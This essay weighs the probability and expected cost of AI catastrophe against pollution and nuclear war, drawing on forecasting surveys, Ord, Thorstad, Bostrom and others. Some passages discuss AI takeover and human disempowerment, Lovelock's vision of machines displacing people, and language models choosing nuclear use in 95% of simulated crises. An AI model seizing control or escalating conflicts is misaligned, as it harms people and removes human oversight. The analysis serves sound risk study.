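In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that experts saw a 20% chance, within five years, of AI either acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing enough damage to kill millions of people. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% chance the institute's panel gave for 2030, even assuming rapid progress.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people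 or cost more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it cost that much. The team's summary, *New paper*, lists "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as a third alternative.

Even allowing for this, the estimates look high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure. Still, the institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with only a quarter of that chance, or about 16%, falling before 2031. Experts who rate 24 dangers one at a time may assign each too high a probability.

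The Delphi study covers only dangers from AI, so it can't show whether other threats are larger. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* covers 28 risks of many kinds and ranks them by how important people in governments, business and civil society think they are. These rankings can explain what governments will act on, but they can't replace probabilities.

### A century and a decade

Many discussions of existential risk still begin with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters' extinction estimates for the two differ by a factor of five.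 Some of this gap arises because Ord also counts outcomes in which an AI keeps people alive but powerless, which are not extinction.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme cases less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of New START. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also stopped funding it.

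Ord thought some developments in AI had lowered the risk and others had raised it. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, and they weren't naturally agents with goals of their own, but the largest companies on Earth had joined the race to build AI. The point about agents is less reassuring now that developers sell AI agents. Ord published no new estimates. He had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. His figures are best read as one well-informed person's rough idea of how large each risk is.

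The order is different in a ten-year forecast. In October 2024 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in prediction contests, estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. The group gave war a 23% chance, a natural pandemic 22%, AI 10%, climate change 2.5% and biological weapons 2.2%. It had tried to make its list complete, but still gave a 21% chance to something not on it.

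These forecasters could use historical records for war and disease. One calculated from death rates between 1400 and 2000 that a war on this scale had a 21.5% chance in ten years. Four pandemics in the past century were large enough to count, which implies a chance of about 34% in ten years, and the group lowered this because medicine has improved. It had no such record for AI, and the individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives less weight to the highest answers, and got 9.7%. An ordinary average of the six answers is 17%. The choice of average makes almost no difference for war, where the answers were closer together.

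Events could also count more than once. If an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the attack would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the XPT's. Air pollution kills several million people every year but isn't on the list, so the forecast covers new disasters rather than the total harm that human institutions do.

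### People who work on the danger

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leading people in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

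These people have thought about the question longer than almost anyone, but few people would join their group without believing the risk was large. Someone who studied the arguments in 2020 and found them weak probably moved on to other work and did not attend the 2026 summit. One critic who knows the field estimated that the circle from which the organisers drew their guests represents perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The group's median estimate can show what its members believe, but it would probably be high whether or not they were right. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of a much wider group of AI researchers, the median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task.

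The summit's guests could still be right. Most people who study volcanoes also think volcanoes are dangerous, but they can point to eruptions, and a sceptic can check their forecasts.

The question also covered every cause, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from effects such as a nuclear war that followed the collapse of civilisation. Respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment, and some excluded a future in which AI makes the decisions but human values survive. One put extinction alone below 10%. The 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are not directly comparable, because they do not both measure extinction from AI.

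### Why the numbers are hard to combine

An average of these figures would not be the probability of any particular event, because the forecasts cover different periods and outcomes. Ord's run to 2120, Carlsmith's to 2070 and Samotsvety's to 2034. Some estimate the chance of deaths and others the chance of losing control.

Estimates also vary enormously within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. For superforecasters and experts combined, the middle 90% of non-zero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The median of 0.38% does not show that some people find the idea absurd while others think it quite likely. The mean would be much higher because the few large answers would dominate it. Estimates of nuclear extinction vary less, but still by several orders of magnitude.

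The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than which risk it covers. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 30 million. One of the institute's staff thought that experienced forecasters would be less affected by the wording, which is plausible. But even a hundredth of that effect would be far larger than the gap between the superforecasters' estimates for AI and nuclear war.

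Careful forecasters can also contradict one another. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In a later study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, another group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a nuclear attack would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The second outcome requires far fewer deaths, so it should be much more likely than the first. The five-year difference in deadlines can't explain why its estimate is lower, so at least one group's estimate must have been far from correct.

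Ratios within a single survey are safer to compare, because a respondent who is pessimistic about everything will raise both figures. The median estimates of both the superforecasters and the specialists make extinction by 2100 about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. Ord's estimates make existential catastrophe 100 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. All three rank AI as the larger risk, though many of the specialists had read the same arguments as Ord. For global catastrophe, the superforecasters and the specialists disagree about which risk is larger.

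More of the XPT's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Bostrom thinks AGI exists, but the estimates of extinction are almost impossible to check, even by waiting. Suppose someone considers the worried group's 2023 estimate of 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally likely to be right, and no catastrophe happens by 2100. The sceptics had given that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group 80%. The probability that the sceptics were right would then be 0.9988 ÷ (0.9988 + 0.80), or about 56%, an increase of only six percentage points after 77 years.

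## How to weigh observed harm against uncertain catastrophe

"Present" and "speculative" can describe a harm's timing, the evidence for it or its size, and human institutions and AI both cause harms of each kind. This complicates the view, held by many people, that present harms should come before speculative ones because pollution kills people every year and nobody can check the estimates of extinction.

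### What "present" and "speculative" mean

The contrast between observed harm and uncertain catastrophe may be between harms happening now and harms that may happen later. It may be between harms that researchers know from counting similar events and harms they infer from an argument about new conditions. Or it may be between limited harms, which most people survive, and total ones.

| Harm | Now or later | Evidence | Limited or total |
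|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Now, and for decades to come | Frequencies, with the help of a model | Limited |
| Nuclear war | Any day, or never | Two bombings, near misses and models | Vast, but probably with survivors |
| Biased AI systems | Now | Frequencies, where outsiders can see the records | Limited |
| Superintelligence | Years or decades away, if ever | Argument, plus incidents with weaker systems | Possibly total |

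The pollution figures come from a model, as Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) notes, so even they rely partly on argument. They are still strong evidence because researchers can check the model against millions of real illnesses, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

Some harms from AI are well documented too. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software underrated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from about 18% to 47%. The developers had the software predict the wrong thing. People fear a similar mistake with superintelligence, but here the damage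 was limited and outsiders could find it in the records.

Human institutions already own nuclear warheads, but the evidence that a nuclear war would kill billions comes from models. A strict preference for observed harm would put pollution and biased software ahead of both nuclear war and superintelligence, so it wouldn't favour either institutions or AI.

Timing is a weak reason to prefer one harm over another, because a death in 2060 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. Economists often discount future benefits by about 3% a year, partly because money invested now can grow. Applied to lives, that rate would make a death in 2100 count for about a ninth of a death in 2026. Toby Ord rejects discounting lives this way, and so does a largely critical review of his book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books (2021). Later generations may know more, which can be a practical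 reason to wait, but it is a poor reason when the danger could take away their chance to act.

The comparison depends mainly on the quality of the evidence and the size of the possible harm. The evidence is stronger for harm from human institutions, but the harm from advanced AI could be larger. Expected loss is the usual way to combine these two factors.

### Pollution and extinction on one scale

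Suppose pollution kills nine million people a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. Over those 74 years it would kill about 670 million. If extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive, its expected loss is the same when its probability *p* satisfies

*p* × 8.2 billion = 670 million

so *p* is about 8%. If extinction is less likely than that, pollution is the larger expected loss.

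The figure of nine million deaths is for 2019, and air pollution accounts for nearly three-quarters of them, according to Newswise. Down To Earth's *Air pollution killing nine million a year as warming worsens air quality* (2025) reports that the UN still uses the figure. *Investing in climate and clean air action can deliver 15-fold returns*, from IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, gives newer figures for air pollution alone. In 2025, outdoor pollution from human activity contributed to 6.4 million deaths and smoke inside homes to 2 million, for a total of 8.4 million if the two counts don't overlap.

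The table starts with the original figure, then changes one assumption at a time from the 8.4 million.

| Assumption | Loss from pollution by 2100 | Matching probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nine million deaths a year, all pollution | 670 million deaths | 8.1% |
| 8.4 million deaths a year, air only | 622 million deaths | 7.6% |
| Deaths rise by 0.55% a year | 765 million deaths | 9.3% |
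| Deaths fall steadily to zero in 2100 | 311 million deaths | 3.8% |
| Only deaths that known measures could prevent | 426 million deaths | 5.2% |
| Healthy years lost instead of deaths | 15 billion years | 4.0% |

Deaths from chronic illnesses caused by air pollution rose by 13% between 2000 and 2023, according to the NCD Alliance, a network of health organisations. They could easily fall if poor countries clean up their air as rich ones did.

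The last row allows for the age of the victims. UNEP's *Hidden assets* (2026) defines premature deaths as deaths "brought forward", and gives lost years of life as another way to measure them. By the Health Effects Institute's figures, the 6.8 million deaths from these chronic illnesses in 2023 correspond to 161 million lost years of healthy life, or about 24 years each. The average person alive today has perhaps 45 years left, so each person would lose more years in an extinction. The figure of 24 is rough because it includes years of illness and leaves out most of the infants whom pollution kills, who lose a whole lifetime.

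The 25 measures in the UNEP report, such as cleaner cooking and stricter controls on industry, could together prevent 144 million deaths by 2050. That puts the avoidable share at 69% of the 210 million deaths that would occur in 25 years at the present rate. IIASA says each dollar spent on tackling climate change and air pollution together returns about $15 in benefits. It identifies institutional barriers, including weak enforcement and poor coordination within governments, as the main obstacle, which could delay the measures by almost eight years. So pollution remains deadly largely because of how institutions work, even though the remedies are known and pay for themselves.

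The risk of extinction may also be only partly avoidable. To save as many people as the clean-air measures, work on AI would have to lower the probability of extinction by 5.2 percentage points. The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, so by their estimate even eliminating that risk would save far fewer people.

Taking the lower choice in every row reduces the matching probability to about 1.4%. The AI experts' median estimate of 3% falls between that and the 7.6% in the second row, so whether AI or pollution ranks first depends on the assumptions. With the superforecasters' estimate, pollution ranks first in both cases.

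The same method can compare AI with nuclear war. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed a tenth of humanity, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the superforecasters' median forecasts would imply about 45 million expected deaths from AI and 38 million from nuclear weapons. But a large nuclear war could kill several times that minimum, so nuclear weapons may well be the larger threat to people now alive.

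### What the last 1% is worth

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the first war would leave 82 million people alive. Killing them too would increase the death toll by about 1%, but it would also prevent all the generations that could have descended from them.

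Nick Bostrom estimated this loss in 2013. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. By the same estimate, a chance of extinction of about 1 in 16 million would be as bad as all the air pollution deaths to 2100. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's number should worry far more about extinction than about pollution. They should probably also rank AI above nuclear war, since both groups in the XPT thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

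Philosophers disagree about whether those missing lives would be a loss. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children and humanity died out peacefully. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, such a refusal would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson saw nothing wrong with it, because he thought morality is "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On Narveson's view, a violent extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and the matching probability stays at about 7.6%. Thorstad points out that someone could use such a view to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, though that is convincing only if nobody dies or suffers in the process.

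If creating a happy person is neutral, as Narveson holds, then creating a miserable one seems to be neutral too, which almost nobody accepts. Bostrom's position depends on future lives being good on the whole. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, would count the absence of future people as a benefit.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a middle position, which the reviewer in The New York Review of Books prefers to Ord's. Scheffler thinks people would find it deeply depressing to learn that humanity would end soon after their own deaths, because much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, matters because of the people who come later. On this view, extinction is worse than its death toll, even without giving much weight to people millions of years from now. The matching probability would be lower than 7.6% but far higher than 1 in 16 million.

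### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Bostrom's number assumes that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows what happens without that assumption. Let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives, and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets through the coming century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again. The value of the future, *V*, is therefore

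*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*)

which gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Their chance of getting *v* + *V* would rise from 1 − *r* to 1, so they would gain *r*(*v* + *V*) in expected value. Since *v* + *V* equals *v*/*r*, the gain is exactly *v*.

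The gain doesn't depend on *r*. When the risk is high, there is more to remove but less of a future to protect, and the two effects cancel. Complete safety for a century is worth one extra century of human life, which is a lot, but a small reduction in risk may not be worth much. Lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would gain a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

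A small change to his model separates AI from human institutions. Suppose AI poses a risk *a* in this century only, because people either learn to control it or don't, while institutions pose a risk *h* in every century. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*h*, and removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival by *a*, so

gain = *a* × *v*/*h*

If *a* is 3%, removing the AI risk gains 30 centuries when *h* is 0.1%, three when *h* is 1%, and less than a third of a century when *h* is 10%. So someone who thinks institutions will always be a serious threat to the species has less reason to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of distant generations, because those generations probably won't exist anyway. But making institutions permanently safer would increase the value of preventing an AI catastrophe.

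The argument doesn't reduce the value of saving people who are alive now. It also concerns extinction, and most harm from institutions falls far short of that. If *h* were 0.55%, the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction by 2100, removing a 3% AI risk would still gain between five and six centuries.

Economic growth may give future centuries more people with better lives, which would make preventing catastrophe more valuable, but this mainly strengthens the case for people who already think the risk is low. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries like this one, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000.

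Bostrom's estimate also requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. Even a constant 0.1% risk of extinction per century would make the chance of that practically zero. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) lists neglecting this background risk as one of three errors that inflate the estimated value of preventing extinction.

A high risk may also weaken people's motivation to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, built an economic model in which people who expect extinction become more impatient and invest less in avoiding it. They suggest this could help explain why people do too little about climate change, pandemics and AI. That would not justify the neglect, because people may be wrong to act as though the danger were fixed.

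### If the danger passes

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it first gains the power to destroy itself, and becomes safer if it learns to handle that power. A civilisation that survived this period could then have a very long future.

Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. He assumes that the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The table gives each value as a number of centuries like this one.

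| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on safety. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

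Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither gives a detailed reason to expect it. More international unity would help, because each country now bears only part of the loss from extinction. But several countries already have over 5% of the world's population, so a united humanity would have at most about 20 times as much at stake as any one of them does. The largest gain in the first column of the table requires the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000.

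Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, risk grows with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, further purchases add less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous because of new technology, not because people consume more, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at the Earth. The model also assumes that society spends its resources in the best possible way, but each country has a reason to let others pay for safety.

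These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted. Still, the danger from AI might be brief if the hardest problem is controlling the first superintelligent systems. The danger from institutions is less likely to end, because states can rebuild their arsenals even after abolishing them. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility of AI itself ending the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

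### Tiny probabilities

Multiplying the value of a huge future by a tiny probability can lead to strange conclusions. In a story Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it lets tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else.

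One remedy is to ignore any probability below a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignored in practice. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI is 38 times Buffon's threshold, and their estimate for nuclear extinction is about seven times the threshold. On those estimates, his threshold doesn't justify ignoring either threat.

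The objection has more force against particular efforts to reduce a risk. One researcher's career might lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100 million. But if 100,000 such researchers gave up because each one's effect fell below a threshold, a combined reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be lost, assuming their contributions add up. Drivers could use the same reasoning to ignore their exhaust fumes. It makes more sense to judge a whole programme of work than each person's share, although someone still has to show that the programme would reduce the risk. The objection applies more strongly to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, because nobody can tell whether an action has had so small an effect, or even whether it has made things worse.

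### Risks without a base rate

Another objection is that a probability without a base rate is only a guess. Natural hazards do have a useful record, because humans have survived them for about 3,000 centuries. If they had carried a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 5% (0.999<sup>3000</sup>), so the true risk is probably lower. The New York Review of Books reports Ord's figure of no more than 1 in 10,000 per century, but survival alone can't establish a limit that low.

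Human-made dangers are too recent to provide a base rate for human extinction. States have had nuclear weapons for 81 years, and nobody has built a superintelligence. This is a reason to distrust estimates of extinction risk from both human institutions and AI. For catastrophes short of extinction, the lack of a base rate is a stronger reason to doubt estimates of AI risk, because wars and famines have killed millions before. Estimates for AI also depend on whether we compare it to earlier technologies, which have never caused human extinction, or to more capable competitors, which have driven many species extinct.

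Arguments have sometimes correctly predicted things that had never happened. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within 12 years atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Arguments can also dispel fears. Some of the bomb's designers worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations, which relied on a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, showed that it would not. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals an advanced AI would have, so arguments that it will or won't cause a catastrophe deserve less confidence.

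The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Some critics conclude that extinction from AI is uncertain in Knight's sense, so nobody should calculate with it. But refusing to give a number can amount to treating the probability as zero, which is also a guess. Someone who gave equal weight to the 2023 sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% would get an average of about 10%. That figure includes existential catastrophes in which people survive, so it can't be used directly in the comparison with pollution. It does show that uncertainty can be a reason for more concern, though the result depends almost entirely on how much one trusts the worried group.

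### Precaution

Precautionary principles are meant for cases where the odds are unclear. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This modest rule supports inexpensive steps against both nuclear war and misaligned AI.

A stronger rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that this makes sense only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking more risk, and can't accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Those outcomes must also be realistic, because otherwise any imagined catastrophe would justify precaution. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions. But a patient whose disease AI might cure would care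 a great deal about the gains, and critics such as Thorstad doubt that an AI takeover is realistic enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every choice, because doing nothing has dangers too. If a country stops developing AI, a less careful rival might build it first. If a country gives up its nuclear weapons, another might threaten it with theirs. Maximin therefore doesn't settle the ranking unless people agree on which worst outcomes are realistic.

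A case for caution can also use probabilities while giving little weight to distant generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who wants the best for society but discounts the future by 3% a year. AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone. If the only danger came at the moment of an AI takeover, the planner should accept AI only if the chance of extinction was below 0.28%. The limit is so low because extra wealth improves people's lives less and less as they get richer, so even enormous riches can't make up for a modest chance of extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above this limit. The exact limit depends on the discount rate and on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

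We can afford many precautions without knowing the exact probability of catastrophe. The New York Review of Books cites Ord's estimate that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on preventing technological self-destruction, which is less than a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream. The review objects to the lack of an upper limit on such spending. On Ord's reasoning, making the future safer would increase its expected length and so create a duty to spend still more on protecting it. Halving the risk in every century would roughly double the future's value, and removing all human-made risk could multiply it more than a thousandfold. These calculations are a reason to limit sacrifice, but present spending is so small that they are hardly a reason to refuse the next precaution.

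## Whether advanced AI would reduce or increase the other risks

Advanced AI could reduce or increase the risks from human institutions, though comparisons between the two usually treat their risks as independent. If safe AI could help to end hunger or prevent a nuclear war, delaying it would lead to more deaths, and people who fear human institutions most might have the strongest reason to build it. If AI instead makes wars faster and rulers more powerful, the same people have a reason to delay it.

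### AI as a remedy

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that safe machines could help solve the other problems that sceptics often say should come before AI safety. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, success might bring much longer healthy lives, enough wealth for everyone to live as billionaires do now, and far better tools for cooperation and government.

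Existing systems provide some support for this. Ord recounts that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted 200 million. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial, in 71 patients with a fatal lung disease, of a drug that AI had helped to design. Those on the highest dose breathed slightly better after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo got slightly worse. The same year, the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers to help them decide when to sow.

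A drug designed with AI would still need years of trials, and someone would still have to build the power stations it helped design. The larger difficulty is that many of the failures people blame on institutions don't come from ignorance. Governments already know how to clean the air, for example, and the measures pay for themselves. AI would probably help most where it makes the harmless option cheaper, as substitutes made it cheaper to stop using the gases that damaged the ozone layer. It would help less where powerful people gain from the harm.

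Better coordination would therefore matter more than better science. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions and help them avoid war. In a Google DeepMind experiment published in 2024, members of the British public discussed divisive questions, and 56% of the time they preferred an AI system's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's. But unlike rival governments, they had little to lose by agreeing. Ord concludes from Covid-19 that even a common threat unites people for only a few months.

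### Lovelock's *Novacene*

The English scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis, had a more radical reason for optimism. According to that hypothesis, living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life, partly by keeping it cool as the Sun slowly brightens. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI systems would soon design and build their own successors. He called these beings cyborgs and expected them to become thousands of times more intelligent than people.

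Lovelock did not fear cyborgs because he thought they would need people and the rest of the living world to keep the Earth cool, as overheating would be bad for cyborgs too. He makes this argument in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), which he adapted from the book. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he also expected them to use other kinds of geoengineering to cool the Earth, which would make the planet better able to withstand shocks such as a severe volcanic eruption.

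Even if Lovelock was right about the climate, the forests and plankton that help to cool the Earth don't need people. A machine trying to keep the planet cool might protect them from people, who are now heating it. Machines capable of large-scale geoengineering might also stop needing life at all, and Lovelock said only that they would need it "initially at least". He thought cyborgs might see people much as people see plants, and might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits its collection. So his remedy for climate change involves disempowering people, which he accepted with some pride in what humanity had produced. Someone who wants people to govern themselves would think it replaces a limited catastrophe with a permanent one.

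### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also asks readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. Those discoveries include penicillin and oral contraceptives, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. At ten times the speed, the 27 years between the first bomb and the first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals would have been less than three.

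*The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that the main danger is the collapse of states under rapid economic change. In that case, AI could destroy the institutions that people would need to manage later AI. The essay's scenario compresses 5,000 years of economic history into a couple of months, which is hard to believe when factories and power lines take years to build. But the order of events matters even at a slower pace, because AI can't strengthen institutions it has already overwhelmed.

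### Faster decisions in war

Armed forces want AI because it can find targets and sort reports faster than staff officers can. Some Ukrainian drones already steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In a nuclear crisis, each side might leave more of the judgement to machines because it expects the other to react within seconds. Petrov had only minutes in 1983, but he used them to question the computer's warning.

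In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This is weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, because nothing was at stake in the games and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions. It is stronger evidence against trusting such models as advisers. AI could also make false alarms rarer, since a better warning system might not have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, as the Soviet system did in 1983.

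AI could also give states a new reason to fight. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race in which each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that believed it was losing might attack its rival's data centres while it still could. Frelinger and Mueller propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little.

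### Dangerous knowledge in more hands

Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and fewer still know how. Ord argues that as AI helps more people acquire the skills, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to cause a pandemic. In 2025 researchers including members of the non-profit SecureBio tested AI systems on practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

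A written test doesn't measure laboratory skill. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted ordinary laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but newer ones are more capable, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

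AI also helps defenders. Ord favours protections that don't help attackers, such as cleaner indoor air and sequencing that detects unfamiliar germs in wastewater. These need buildings, equipment and public money, so they may spread more slowly than knowledge.

### Electricity and the climate

In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, or just under 3%. AI accounts for much of the growth. The share can be far larger locally, as in Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

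The agency also estimated that if firms widely adopted existing AI tools, for example to run factories and buildings more efficiently, they could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times the emissions from powering data centres. But it saw nothing under way that would ensure this adoption, whereas companies are already building the data centres. On these figures, AI's electricity use is a small part of the climate problem, and its larger effect will depend on what people use it for. An economy growing much faster than today's could still burn more fuel unless governments required clean power.

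### Who gets the gains

AI can reduce inequality within a single workplace. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an AI assistant raised the productivity of about 5,000 customer-support workers by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least skilled. Across the whole economy, AI could increase inequality if profits go mainly to the owners of chips and models. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares.

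Power could become more concentrated than wealth. If progress is steady, a laboratory a year behind its rival stays a year behind. But if AI begins to improve itself and progress speeds up sharply, the leader could soon be many years ahead in practice, a point Ord makes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A group with a lead that large could make itself impossible to remove, even if its AI followed every instruction, whereas the other harms in this list might be reversible.

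### State risks and step risks

AI could increase or reduce the other risks, so when to build it depends on how those risks accumulate over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds. A **state risk** comes from being in a particular condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A **step risk** comes from moving to a new condition, and people face it once. Taking longer over the move doesn't automatically make it more or less dangerous.

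Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as countries keep their arsenals. A takeover by the first superintelligent systems is closer to a step risk, because it arises during a transition. If people get through that transition, they may have systems that permanently lower the risk of war. However, a single technology can bring both kinds of risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step that created a lasting state risk, and AI that people could misuse would do the same.

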